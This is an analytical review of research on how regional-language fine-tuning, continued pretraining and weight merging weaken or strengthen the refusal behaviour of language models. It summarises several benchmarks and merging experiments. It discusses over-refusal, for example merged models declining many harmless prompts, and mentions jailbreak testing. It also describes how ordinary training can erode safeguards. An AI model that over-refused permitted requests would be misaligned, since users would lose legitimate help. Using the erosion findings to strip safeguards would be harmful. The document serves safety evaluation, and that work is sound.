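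Compliance rose more in languages with more material, which is perhaps surprising. The correlation concerns the change after adaptation, not the level, so it does not contradict the common finding that safety training protects speakers of small languages less well. The evidence is also weak, because each correlation is based on nine languages and the researchers calculated twelve of them. A strict correction for twelve tests would require a p-value below about 0.004, which neither result reaches. Irish, which ranks lowest of the nine on the scale, also had the poorest translations.

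Hawkins and colleagues also compared each variant's activations with its parent's. In each model, they found the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, then subtracted the parent's direction from the variant's. They used a layer about 80 per cent of the way through the network, where variants and parents had usually diverged most. They then kept only the two dimensions along which these differences varied most, which captured 65 to 78 per cent of the variation, and measured how far each variant had moved from its parent.

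In the four-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen models, variants that moved only a little refused more than the parent, while those that moved further had compliance rates closer to the parent's. In both Llama models, compliance increased most in the variants that moved least, and variants that moved further went back to refusing. The smallest Gemma and Qwen models showed no consistent relationship. Training in English caused the largest movement in five of the six models, yet the English variants often behaved most like their parents.

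Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a small shift leaves a model uncertain about a request, and that Llama models then comply while the larger Gemma and Qwen refuse. This is possible, but they measured only distance and compliance, not uncertainty. Distance also doesn't capture direction, so two variants could have moved equally far in opposite directions. The English variants may account for much of the pattern, since they moved furthest but their behaviour barely changed. The analysis also compares movement only with compliance in English, so it cannot explain why the larger Gemma became so much more compliant in Portuguese.

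### Translated instructions and regional data

The dataset consists of only 1,000 general instructions, written in English and then translated, and includes no regional texts such as Portuguese law or Indian schoolbooks. This helps isolate the effect of language, because a real regional dataset would also change the subject matter. But the percentages don't carry over to an adapter trained on court rulings or local news, which could do more or less damage. The harmful requests were also translated, so they test whether a Portuguese variant will explain how to build a bomb, but not how it handles something that is dangerous or illegal mainly in Brazil.

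The quality of the training data and translations also varied between languages. Native speakers checked a tenth of each training set and found 17 per cent of the Irish examples inaccurate and only 57 per cent fully accurate. In every other language, at most 2 per cent were inaccurate. This may be why Irish was the exception for the smallest Gemma, so the result does not show that Irish is a safe language to train in. For both Irish and Tagalog, only 74 per cent of the answers kept their meaning when translated back for the judge model, compared with 91 to 99 per cent for the other languages.

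After a reviewer complained that the first Hindi translations kept too many English words, the researchers told the translation model to use everyday Hindi and no Latin script. They did not give this instruction for the other languages. Of the three languages in the table, Hindi training produced the highest English compliance in the smallest Gemma and the lowest in the smallest Qwen. The style of the Hindi text could explain some of these differences.

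The base models for national projects usually have at least seven or eight billion parameters. In an appendix, Hawkins and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Qwen models of eight and 14 billion parameters on the English and Hindi data, with the gentler ratio. The Llama became more compliant with English requests, and the increase was larger after English training than after Hindi training, whereas the order was reversed in the smallest Llama. Both Qwen models, including the only model above eight billion parameters, started with higher compliance and became less compliant, by amounts that varied with the language. Compliance therefore still drifts at this size, in a direction that depends on the model family.

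### A language the parent barely knows

The models in that study officially support all nine of its languages. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *Tongue-Tied*, trained adapters for a Llama 3 model of about eight billion parameters on Newari, a language of Nepal that the model could not write. They used the 52,000 Alpaca examples, machine-translated into Newari. They also made an artificial language by reversing the letters of every Newari word, so that the model could not rely on vocabulary shared with Hindi or Nepali.

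The Newari variant gave unsafe answers to 32 per cent of harmful requests in English and 44 per cent in Newari. The reversed-language variant did so for 28 per cent in English and 65 per cent in the reversed language. Upadhayay and Behzadan give no rates for the parent model, so we can't tell exactly how much of this the training caused. It probably caused most of it, at least in English, because Bach and colleagues found that the closely related Llama 3.1 gave harmful responses 1.4 per cent of the time before training, though they used different requests.

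Another of their comparisons doesn't need that baseline. They trained two more variants after replacing a tenth of the training examples with translation pairs between English and the new language. Unsafe answers in English rose from 32 to 44 per cent for Newari and from 28 to 42 per cent for the reversed language, while the rates in the new languages barely changed. Harmless translation pairs, which are an obvious thing to include when teaching a model a language, made the variants less safe in English.

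Upadhayay and Behzadan argue that the model's safety is tied to English, because safe answers went with higher probabilities for English tokens in the last layers. But the variants trained with translation pairs had higher English probabilities than the others and still gave more unsafe answers, so English probabilities alone cannot explain whether an answer is safe.

Few others have studied this. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic review of 50 papers selected from about 1,500. Its passage on the risks of fine-tuning a model on a new language cites only the Newari experiments.

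### Longer training on ordinary text

Regional projects often have few examples of requests and answers in a language but plenty of web pages and news. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining instruction-trained 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models on 200 million tokens of such text. They trained separate variants for Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo, either updating all the weights or using AdaLoRA, a form of LoRA that redistributes rank among the matrices during training. They also trained a newer model, OLMo 3, on Igbo only.

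The table shows their scores on a set of English safety tests and on translation from English into the new language. Higher is better for both, and the OLMo 2 figures are averages over the five languages.

| Parent | Version | English safety | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | parent | 85.1 | 20.1 |
| | adapter | 82.4 | 19.9 |
| | all weights | 79.7 | 30.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | parent | 82.1 | 22.4 |
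| | adapter | 79.9 | 23.0 |
| | all weights | 73.7 | 33.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B (Igbo) | parent | 78.6 | 24.6 |
| | all weights | 77.8 | 34.4 |

The adapters preserved most of the English safety score but barely improved translation into the new languages, so they may have preserved safety only because they changed the models less. Among the OLMo 2 variants with all weights updated, the 13-billion-parameter model lost more than the 7-billion-parameter one, and its Hausa variant fell furthest, to 65.7. These results give no sign that the larger size protects a model.

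The seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with an adapter scored lower for safety when trained on more Igbo text, with 83.7 after 20 million tokens and 80.5 after 200 million.

OLMo 3 kept its safety behaviour much better. It learned to translate into Igbo about as well as could be expected after this training. Its safety score dropped by less than one point while its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 85.3 to 66.6 per cent, so refusals evidently do not always weaken before other abilities. This result comes from one language and one run of the safety tests, and it is unclear why the newer model's safety score fell so little. Yamaguchi and colleagues also kept OLMo 2 close to its original safety scores, at 85.0 and 80.5, by freezing the weights that mattered most for its existing abilities. Those variants translated as well as the ones with all weights updated, so a model can learn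 a language without losing its English refusals.

All these safety scores are for English, and the Portuguese result for Gemma shows that they may reveal little about the new language. Two older studies tested the new language, but they measured toxic text, not refusals. Chen and Lee (2024), in *InstructionCP*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 100 million tokens of Traditional Chinese. Training on plain text raised the toxicity score from 0.14 to 0.26 for Chinese prompts, but only from 0.10 to 0.12 for English ones. When they put the same text inside the markers that normally surround an assistant's reply, the scores were 0.16 for Chinese and 0.07 for English. The format of the training text can apparently matter as much as its content, perhaps because the markers make the training more like the conversations in which the model learned its behaviour.

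Plain text doesn't always have this effect. In *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on plain text in seven languages, including Burmese, Tamil and Amharic. They updated only the outermost four layers and the parts that convert tokens to and from activations. The variants did better than the original models on tests of toxicity and implicit hate in the new languages. However, the tests check whether a model gives harmless sentences a higher probability than hateful ones. A model can improve at that by understanding the language better, and might still answer a request for a poison recipe.

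Training in many languages can also strengthen refusals if the data includes examples of them. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that after a Llama 3.1 Instruct model was trained further on multilingual safety examples, the share of 315 harmful prompts that succeeded fell from 1.6 to 0.3 per cent in English and from 4.3 to 1.6 per cent in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. These rates don't show whether the model also began to refuse harmless requests in those languages. A general increase in refusals would lower the rates too.

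## Released regional models compared with their parents

Hawkins and colleagues trained their variants themselves, so they knew which model each one started from. Released regional models are harder to study. They have usually been through continued pretraining, several rounds of instruction training and sometimes merging, as SEA-LION has, and outside testers mostly rank them against one another. We can detect safety drift from such a ranking only if we know which model each variant came from and the testers gave that model the same prompts.

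### Two kinds of starting model

Companies often release an open model in two versions. Google's Gemma 2, for example, comes as a pretrained model and as a finished model that has also had instruction and safety training. If a variant of the finished model refuses less than its parent, the adaptation has weakened the refusal behaviour it started with. The pretrained model rarely refuses, so a developer who starts from it has to teach refusal, and a poor safety score may only mean that the developer skipped this step.

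In that second case, the finished Gemma is more a sibling of the regional model than its parent. A ministry choosing between the two should still compare them to see which is safer. But regional training didn't cause the difference by removing refusals, because the model it started from had almost none. A method that protects refusals during training would therefore not have helped.

A model built from a pretrained base may still pick up safety behaviour through merging. The Gemma version of SEA-LION v3 started from the pretrained model, but the later merge with Google's instruction-tuned Gemma may have brought in some of Google's refusals.

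### Indonesian models

*IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on harmful prompts written or adapted for Indonesia. The researchers machine-translated about 1,470 general prompts from two English collections, and a native speaker edited them and replaced foreign details, for instance changing a prompt about Africans to one about Papuans. Another 1,042 prompts concern local matters such as religion, ethnic groups, separatism, disputed history and the supernatural. The researchers wrote 321 of these by hand, used an open model to generate more in the same style, and checked the results. They also translated 500 prompts sampled from the whole set into colloquial Indonesian and three local languages, and native speakers corrected the translations.

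GPT-4o judged each answer with a few yes-or-no questions in Indonesian, and a single "yes" made the answer unsafe. An answer could count as unsafe for helping with a crime, but also for making a supernatural claim without explaining that science has not confirmed it, or for giving only one side of a historical controversy. The rates are therefore not compliance rates like those Hawkins and colleagues measured. On 200 answers in formal and colloquial Indonesian, GPT-4o mostly agreed with human annotators.

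The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to the 500 sampled prompts. The researchers skipped languages that a model does not support.

| Model | Formal Indonesian | Colloquial | Javanese | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor2 8B | 40.2 | 32.8 | 39.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 19.8 | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.0 | 18.2 | – | – |
| SahabatAI 9B | 13.6 | 19.8 | 26.6 | 34.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 11.4 | 13.2 | – | – |
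| SEA-LION v3 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 25.0 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 11.6 |
| SeaLLM 3 7B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 14.0 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4 | 4.8 | – | – |

On the other 2,014 prompts, all in formal Indonesian, the rates were 36.7 per cent for Sailor2, 24.4 for Llama, 19.3 for SahabatAI and 5.2 for Gemma.

SahabatAI, an Indonesian model, gave unsafe answers about three times as often as Gemma 2 in formal Indonesian and four times as often in colloquial Indonesian. Its file name identifies it as a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with continued pretraining, but doesn't show whether it began as Google's pretrained or instruction-tuned version. The continued pretraining may therefore have weakened Google's safety tuning, or the model may never have had that tuning.

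Malicious requests also account for little of the gap. On the 500 formal prompts, SahabatAI gave 68 unsafe answers and Gemma gave 22. Of the 46 extra answers, 22 concerned local sensitivities, nine concerned misinformation and six were responses to malicious requests. A model trained on a great deal of Indonesian text may have learned to talk about spirits and rituals as many Indonesians do, which counts against it in this test. On the prompts about local sensitivities, SahabatAI's unsafe rate was 25.2 per cent in formal Indonesian and 54.5 per cent in Sundanese. There is no Gemma score in Sundanese for comparison, but GPT-4o's rate on the same prompts was 15.4 per cent.

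It is unclear which version of SEA-LION Azmi and colleagues tested, and the conclusion depends on it. Their results list a nine-billion-parameter model, which would be the Gemma version, but the file they name is the eight-billion-parameter Llama version. If they tested the Llama version, it was safer than its parent, the finished Llama 3.1 (11.0 per cent unsafe against 19.8), but if they tested the Gemma version, it was less safe than its finished sibling (11.0 against 4.4). The file name is probably more reliable, because Ng and colleagues themselves once call the Llama version "9B". In that case, the variant became safer despite its continued pretraining, perhaps because it was trained on answers written by larger Gemma and Qwen models and learned some of Gemma's caution from them.

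SeaLLM 3 did much better than Qwen 2.5, but it descends from Qwen 2, which Azmi and colleagues didn't test. They also don't identify Sailor2's parent, so its poor result can't show whether it drifted from that parent. Sailor2's answers were unusually long, averaging about 2,150 characters in formal Indonesian compared with 1,000 for Gemma, so the judge had more chances to find a false or unsupported statement. Length doesn't explain SahabatAI's result, because its answers were about half as long as Gemma's.

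### Safety training for Sailor2

Azmi and colleagues then tried to improve the safety of Sailor2, the least safe model in their test. They turned the 2,014 prompts outside the sample into a training set, IndoSafety-Train, and had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each. They trained a small rank-4 adapter on 80 per cent of these examples, about 1,600, in a single pass. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to the 500 test prompts before and after.

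| Language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Formal Indonesian | 40.2 | 7.0 |
| Colloquial Indonesian | 32.8 | 5.8 |
| Javanese | 39.2 | 9.0 |
| Sundanese | 35.6 | 9.0 |

All the training examples were in formal Indonesian, yet the rates in Javanese and Sundanese fell almost as far. This fits the earlier finding that refusals in different languages depend on a shared direction in the activations. The improvement varied more by subject than by language. In formal Indonesian, unsafe answers to malicious requests fell from 39 to 1, but unsafe answers to prompts about misinformation fell only from 33 to 15. A model can learn to refuse from a few examples, but those examples won't give it the facts it needs to correct a false claim.

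The repaired model's scores on six Indonesian tests of knowledge and reasoning changed little, by between −0.9 and +0.4 percentage points. However, Azmi and colleagues didn't test whether it refuses harmless requests. They had told GPT-4o to write training answers that firmly reject prejudice or decline the request, and a model trained on these may also decline an innocent question about Kejawen, a Javanese spiritual tradition.

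The training and test prompts also came from the same pool, and GPT-4o both wrote the training answers and judged the results. The repair would probably look less complete on independently written prompts.

The repair doesn't show whether Sailor2 had lost its refusals or never properly learned them, since 1,600 examples might be enough in either case. One pass over so few examples takes almost no compute compared with continued pretraining, so developers save very little compute by leaving out safety training in the local language.

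### Thai models and their relatives

Researchers have tested more pairs of related models in Thai. Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues (2026), in *ThaiSafetyBench*, gave 1,954 harmful Thai prompts to 24 models. They translated 48 per cent of the prompts from an English collection that the Indonesian team had also used. The rest are specific to Thailand and cover matters such as the monarchy, border disputes and etiquette. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged every answer, and the researchers averaged the two results. Gemini was more lenient, but the two judges ranked the models almost identically (Spearman correlation 0.974).

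Each regional model's family is clear from its name in the following list, and the test included a related model of the same size for nearly all of them.

| Regional model | Parameters | Related model in the test | Starting version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v3 | 8 billion | Llama 3.1 Instruct | finished |
| SEA-LION v3 | 70 billion | Llama 3.1 Instruct | unclear from the name |
| Typhoon 2 | 8 and 70 billion | Llama 3.1 Instruct | unclear from the name |
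| Typhoon 2 | 1 and 3 billion | Llama 3.2 | unclear from the name |
| Typhoon 2.1 | 4 and 12 billion | Gemma 3, finished version | unclear from the name |

Only the first row certainly compares a variant with its parent. In the Llama 3.2 row, it is not even clear which Llama was tested. Ukarapol and colleagues list it without the "Instruct" label they give the other instruction-tuned Llamas, and they list the one-billion-parameter model twice and the three-billion-parameter model not at all. If they tested a Llama that was only pretrained, Typhoon 2 would look safer simply because it has had instruction training.

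Across such pairs, Ukarapol and colleagues found no consistent change in the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer. They suggest that the result depends on the training data, such as whether developers include safety examples or filter out malicious text, but they did not test this. The result counts against the idea that continued pretraining on regional text always weakens safety. It can't show how often such training weakens safety, because only some of the variants probably started from models that already refused harmful requests, while the rest had to learn to refuse.

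Typhoon 2 may also have been trained on some of the test prompts, unlike the Llama models it came from, which would give it an advantage. About 19 per cent of the prompts, or some 375, come from a dataset that its developers had used for its safety training. The researchers filtered that dataset for quality, but not for overlap with Typhoon 2's training data.

Within each family, the larger model was safer than the smaller one, so a variant should be compared with a parent of its own size. The same model gave harmful answers more often to prompts about specifically Thai matters than to general ones. A parent that refuses general harmful requests well may therefore have had little protection against local ones even before it was adapted. The test contains only harmful prompts, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score, as Ukarapol and colleagues acknowledge.

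Anyone submitting a model to SCB DataX's *ThaiSafetyBench Leaderboard* must say whether it has had continued pretraining and, if so, name the model it came from. Later comparisons would avoid much of this uncertainty if submitters also gave the exact version of that parent model, pretrained or finished.

### Models built from Llama 3 and Gemma 2

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, attacked language models from several countries with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. They concluded that developers of national models had often neglected even basic safety standards. Two of the models, an early version of the Thai model Typhoon and the Swedish-made Nordic-Llama3, descend from Llama 3, and they used the finished Llama 3 as a baseline.

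Even with that baseline, a weakness in either variant could just as easily come from a lack of safety training as from the loss of the parent's safety behaviour. Chae and colleagues note that neither project documented any safety measures, and they don't say whether the developers started from the pretrained or the finished Llama. Nordic-Llama3 was also generally weak. On multiple-choice questions about six countries, it scored below 30 per cent for three of the five countries outside its own region, and guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent. If it resists attacks poorly, the cause may be a broader lack of ability.

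Chae and colleagues also included HyperCLOVA X and Exaone, two Korean models trained mainly on Korean text, and did not describe either as derived from another company's model. Because neither has a known parent, a low safety score would be concerning but would not be evidence of drift from a parent's behaviour.

BgGPT is a family of Bulgarian models built from Gemma 2 through continued pretraining and instruction training. In *Schützen* (2026), a study of safety in Bulgarian and German, the 27-billion-parameter BgGPT gave safe answers to 99.57 per cent of the Bulgarian prompts, behind only Claude 3.7. The 2.6-billion-parameter version came last. Evidently, a model can score very high on safety in the new language after continued pretraining, at least at the largest size. But the researchers didn't test Gemma 2, so the small version may have inherited its weakness from its parent.

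The scoring was also generous. A quarter of the prompts were harmless questions containing words such as "bomb", and the judge counted any refusal as safe, even a refusal to answer one of these. On a sample of Bulgarian answers labelled by people, GPT-4.1's average recall for safe and unsafe answers was 58.4 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The 99.57 per cent figure is therefore better evidence of how the model ranks against others than of how rarely it is unsafe.

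### Safety results from the developers

Developers of regional models have begun to publish safety results, but few of these show whether a model's safety behaviour has drifted from its parent's. *Jais 2* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic models, uses an existing test of about 5,800 Arabic prompts, more than half of them specific to the region. When the developers checked a sample of answers by hand, they found that many had been wrongly marked unsafe under the test's original judging questions. They revised one question that had asked whether the model refused to answer. On political or historical topics, a balanced answer may be better than a refusal, so under the original questions a variant that learned to discuss such topics well could appear less safe than a parent that avoided them.

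*BYOL* (2026) reports that merging helped models adapted to low-resource languages keep their parent's English behaviour on bias and toxicity. Its developers warn that this probably won't guarantee safety in the new languages and call for separate tests of harmful requests, bias and toxicity there.

AI Singapore has published safety scores for SEA-LION v4.8, which it did not do for version 3. The scores come from *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a test by Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues for safeguard models, which detect harmful content so that another system can block it. The test measures whether a model recognises culturally inappropriate prompts and answers, not whether it refuses. A model could label a request as harmful in the test and still carry it out in conversation.

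The 30-billion-parameter version started from a pretrained Nemotron, so Nvidia's finished Nemotron 3 Nano is its sibling. It scored higher than this sibling in Filipino and Vietnamese, but its score fell from 54.4 to 46.1 in Indonesian and from 56.7 to 45.8 in Thai. (Zero on this scale is what random guessing would achieve.)

AI Singapore describes the starting model for the 120-billion-parameter version as a base model but gives the file name of Nvidia's finished Nemotron 3 Super. The safety score in Tamil rose from zero for the finished Nemotron to 65.6 for AI Singapore's version, probably because the Nvidia model understood Tamil so poorly. The overall Tamil score on SEA-HELM also rose, from 21.8 to 56.4. In Indonesian, which the Nvidia model already handled well, the overall score rose slightly, from 70.8 to 73.1, but the safety score fell from 55.2 to 49.3, so a model that gets better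 at a language doesn't always get better at recognising harm in it.

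## What merging does to refusals and harm recognition

Merging uses no training examples, so a developer who combines a Thai model with a mathematics model may never consider how the result should handle a harmful request. Whether the merged model still refuses then depends on how the weights combine. If two variants descend from the same safety-trained parent, their task vectors, measured from the pretrained model, are s + a and s + b, where s is the weight change that made the parent refuse harmful requests, and a and b are the changes each variant learned afterwards. Their average is s + (a + b)/2, so the merge keeps all of s but only half of each later change.

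If only one of the models had been through safety training, the average would contain half of its safety update, s/2. This wouldn't necessarily produce half the refusals, and might produce nearly all of them or almost none.

### Four ways to combine weights

Linear averaging multiplies each model's weights by a share and adds the results:

θ = Σ α_i θ_i, where the shares α_i add up to 1

For models with a common ancestor, this is the same as adding their task vectors to the ancestor with λ_i = α_i.

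Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, treats the weights of two models as arrows and moves along the arc between their tips, not along the straight line. It scales both arrows to the same length, finds the angle Ω between them, and combines them as

θ = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] θ_1 + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] θ_2

Here t runs from 0 (only model 1) to 1 (only model 2). SLERP is meant to keep the merged weights from shrinking. The plain average of two equally long vectors 60 degrees apart is about 13 per cent shorter than either, and SLERP corrects this by multiplying each by 0.577 instead of 0.5. *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024), which describes the open toolkit behind most of the merges discussed here, suggests that SLERP's curved path often avoids high-loss regions that the straight path crosses.

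Two fine-tuned versions of one parent usually have almost parallel weight vectors, because fine-tuning changes most weights very little. When the angle between them is one degree, an equal SLERP merge multiplies each model's weights by 0.50002, which is practically the same as averaging. Regional developers still use SLERP. For example, the *Amadeus-Verbo Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of Brazilian Portuguese models that its developers merged with the finished Qwen 2.5 models by SLERP, in proportions that varied between layers.

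TIES merges task vectors and is designed to stop them from cancelling each other. It keeps only the largest entries in each vector and sets the rest to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining entries and takes the sign of the total. It averages only the non-zero entries with that sign and adds the result to the common starting model.

The example below merges a vector that adds refusal behaviour to a model with one that adds the ability to grade how harmful a prompt is. All entries are in thousandths, and trimming keeps two out of three.

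| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal vector | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Grading vector | −1.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Refusal vector, trimmed | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Grading vector, trimmed | −1.5 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Total, which decides the sign | +8.5 | +9.8 | 0 |
| TIES result | 10 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Linear average, for comparison | 4.25 | 4.9 | 0.8 |

The refusal vector is about five times as long as the grading vector (12.8 against 2.4). The two are at right angles, since their weight-by-weight products add up to zero (−15 + 14.4 + 0.6), so neither opposes the other overall. But TIES discards the grading vector's reduction to weight 1 and applies the refusal change there at full strength. The products of the merged update with the grading vector add up to −6.2, so the merged model has moved slightly away from what it would have learned in the grading training. Linear averaging would have kept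 exactly half of the grading update.

DARE ("drop and rescale"), proposed in *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), thins out a task vector before merging. It sets each entry to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, an entry of 0.001 becomes zero nine times out of ten and 0.01 otherwise, so its expected value is still 0.001. Each output of a layer is a sum over thousands of weights, so the random errors largely cancel. At this rate, two thinned vectors both change the same weight only about one time in a hundred, so they interfere less. DARE-TIES thins the vectors at random, then elects signs and averages as TIES does.

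Yu and colleagues could remove 90 per cent of the update entries from several fine-tuned models with little loss in performance, and 99 per cent from a mathematics model with 70 billion parameters. This works only if the entries are small. They mostly stay within 0.002 after instruction training, but can reach about 0.03 after continued pretraining. According to the curvature formula for small updates, the damage from random errors grows with the square of their size, so errors 15 times as large would do about 225 times as much damage.

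An experiment with a 13-billion-parameter coding model based on Code Llama supports this. Code Llama is Llama 2 trained on 500 billion more tokens of code. When Yu and colleagues calculated the coding model's task vector relative to Llama 2, dropping only a tenth of the entries cut its score on a programming test from 63.4 to zero. They didn't test refusals, but a regional variant with 200 billion tokens of continued pretraining, like SEA-LION v3, could have the same problem.

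### Refusing without grading

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) tested how two safety behaviours survive a merge. They made two models from the instruction-trained Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, training all its weights with the same settings each time. The first model learned from about 9,000 medical prompts in the CARES dataset to grade each prompt on a four-level scale of harm. The second learned from 262,000 WildJailbreak examples to refuse harmful requests, even when a prompt disguises them. The researchers then merged the two models in equal shares, using each of the four methods.

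They repeated the experiment with a refusal model trained on only 9,000 examples, to match the grading model. The table gives both sets of results in per cent. "Harmless" is the share of harmless prompts that the model did not refuse.

| Model | Grading accuracy: full data | Matched | Adversarial prompts refused: full data | Matched | Harmless: full data | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.3 | – | 28.7 | – | 92.9 | – |
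| Grading model | 77.0 | 77.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Refusal model | 0.8 | 0.4 | 88.0 | 77.0 | 73.8 | 69.1 |
| Linear | 12.7 | 10.5 | 81.1 | 58.8 | 81.0 | 81.9 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 10.5 | 81.2 | 58.8 | 80.5 | 81.9 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 0.4 | 82.2 | 69.2 | 74.3 | 79.1 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 20.0 | 85.3 | 29.2 | 72.9 | 92.4 |

With the full data, the four merged models refused 81 to 85 per cent of the adversarial prompts, nearly as many as the refusal model. Grading accuracy fell from 77.0 to at most 12.9 per cent. On a test with only harmful prompts, all four would appear much safer than the parent. But they also refused 19 to 27 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with 7 per cent for the parent. This matters for regional variants because they often need to make fine distinctions. For example, a German model that declines to design a poster with a swastika should still explain the symbol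 to a history student.

The low grading scores probably overstate how much recognition the merged models lost. Choudhary and colleagues note that these scores are below chance, and guessing among four equally common grades would give 25 per cent. The parent scored only 0.3 per cent, presumably because it answered or refused the prompts instead of grading them. A merged model that declines a dangerous medical question also gets no credit, even if it has recognised the danger. The experiment shows that merging destroyed the ability to report a grade. Researchers would have to examine the model's activations to find out whether it still distinguishes levels of harm internally.

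The two task vectors were almost at right angles (the cosine of the angle between them was 0.011), so they did not conflict in direction. But in every layer, the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that this difference in length caused the collapse, as in the worked example. This is convincing for TIES, which kept the refusal vector's sign in 73.5 per cent of the cases where the two signs differed. The researchers also say that trimming favours the larger vector, but TIES trims each vector separately and normally keeps the same share of both.

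The size explanation is weaker for linear averaging, which keeps half of each update regardless of the other's length. SLERP adds nothing here because the weights were so nearly parallel that MergeKit switched to linear averaging. The refusal update may still have disturbed the grading, since half of it is more than twice as long as the whole grading update. Or half a grading update may be too little to make the model give grades. Merging the grading model with its own parent, without refusal training, would have distinguished between these explanations, but Choudhary and colleagues don't report such a test.

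The matched rerun does not settle the question either. Training on less data made the refusal vector smaller, and the share of its entries above 0.002 fell from 0.10 to 0.002 per cent. Grading did not recover under linear averaging, SLERP or TIES, as it should have if size alone were responsible. Under DARE-TIES it rose to 20.0 per cent, still below chance, while refusals fell from 85.3 to 29.2 per cent, about the same as the parent. The smaller vector also came from a model that refused less to begin with (77.0 against 88.0 per cent), so the rerun changed both the vector's size and the model's refusal rate. Choudhary and colleagues suggest scaling the full-data vectors to the same length before merging, but leave this to future work.

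They also looked for the damage in the attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. Each merge kept between 49 and 65 per cent of the heads that the grading model had needed, but still could not grade. So a developer can't assume a behaviour has survived just because the components look intact. However, the researchers found only one sufficient set of heads for each model, and other sets might have worked equally well.

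The case study covers only one pair of one-billion-parameter models, merged only in equal shares. It gives a reason to measure the size of updates before merging, but we can infer little from its percentages about a 70-billion-parameter regional model.

### Merging with an unsafe model

In the best-known warning about merging, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues tested several popular methods and found that they pass on unsafe behaviour along with expertise. Their remedy applies to methods that use data to choose how much of each model goes into the merge. They generate safety questions and questions from each model's subject, then choose the proportions that work best on both, so that the merge preserves refusals of harmful requests as well as expertise. For a regional variant, the safety questions should be in the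 regional language.

In the Gemma study, the grading model refused only 0.8 per cent of adversarial prompts because it graded them instead, yet the full-data merges that included it refused over 80 per cent. With matched data, the same grading model lowered refusals much further, from 77.0 to 58.8 per cent under linear averaging. How much harm an unsafe model does therefore seems to depend partly on how large its update is compared with the update that produces the refusals.

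Merging can also improve safety. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) compared merging with training a single model on mixed data, in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian. The researchers, all at the Canadian AI company Cohere, started from an early version of the company's eight-billion-parameter Aya 23 model. They trained one model on general data and another on safety data, then merged the two. For comparison, they trained a model on a mixture containing 15 per cent safety data. They ran the comparison once with instruction training only and once with preference training as well.

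The table gives the percentage by which each model reduced harmful answers compared with the parent, and how often GPT-4 preferred that model's ordinary answers to the parent's.

| Model | Instruction training: harm reduction | Preferred | Preference training: harm reduction | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | 41.4 | 70.0 | 39.2 | 70.7 |
| Safety data only | 64.4 | 64.8 | 68.2 | 75.0 |
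| Mixture | 56.6 | 67.4 | 54.7 | 71.0 |
| Linear merge | 49.1 | 76.0 | 48.6 | 75.0 |
| SLERP merge | 58.2 | 72.6 | 57.8 | 78.0 |
| TIES merge | 45.2 | 74.9 | 65.1 | 63.6 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 56.1 | 70.0 | 55.9 | 78.5 |

Aakanksha and colleagues' conclusion that merging works better than mixing data largely holds for ordinary answers, but only four of the eight merges reduced harm more than the mixture did. Every merge in this experiment fell between its two source models on safety, so merging passed safety training on to a more useful model without exceeding the safety model itself.

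SLERP beat linear averaging on harm reduction by about nine points in both columns, which is surprising if the two methods are nearly identical for closely related models. The gap probably arose because the researchers let the models' shares vary between layers for every method except linear averaging. They also report that linear merges reduced harm more than the mixture when the safety model's share was as low as 0.3, which is hard to reconcile with the table, where both linear merges did worse than the mixture.

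Merging by language is closer to what a regional project would do. Aakanksha and colleagues trained six models, one per language, each on a mix containing 15 per cent safety data, and combined them with TIES. The merged model gave up to 6.6 per cent fewer harmful answers than a model trained on all six languages together, and its ordinary answers were slightly better. Merging only the English, French and Spanish models improved safety by about two more points and ordinary answers by about six, which suggests that the languages interfered with one another as more were added.

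An average across languages can hide a loss in one of them. When the researchers merged the general and safety models by SLERP after instruction training, harmful answers fell by 65.1 per cent in Hindi, compared with 47.3 per cent for the mixture. In English, they fell by 64.4 per cent, compared with 69.1 per cent for the mixture.

Preference training reduced harmful answers by 61.2 per cent when it came after a SLERP merge and by 57.8 per cent when it came before. SEA-LION v3 went through preference training before its final merge, so that training could not correct any effect the merge had on its refusals.

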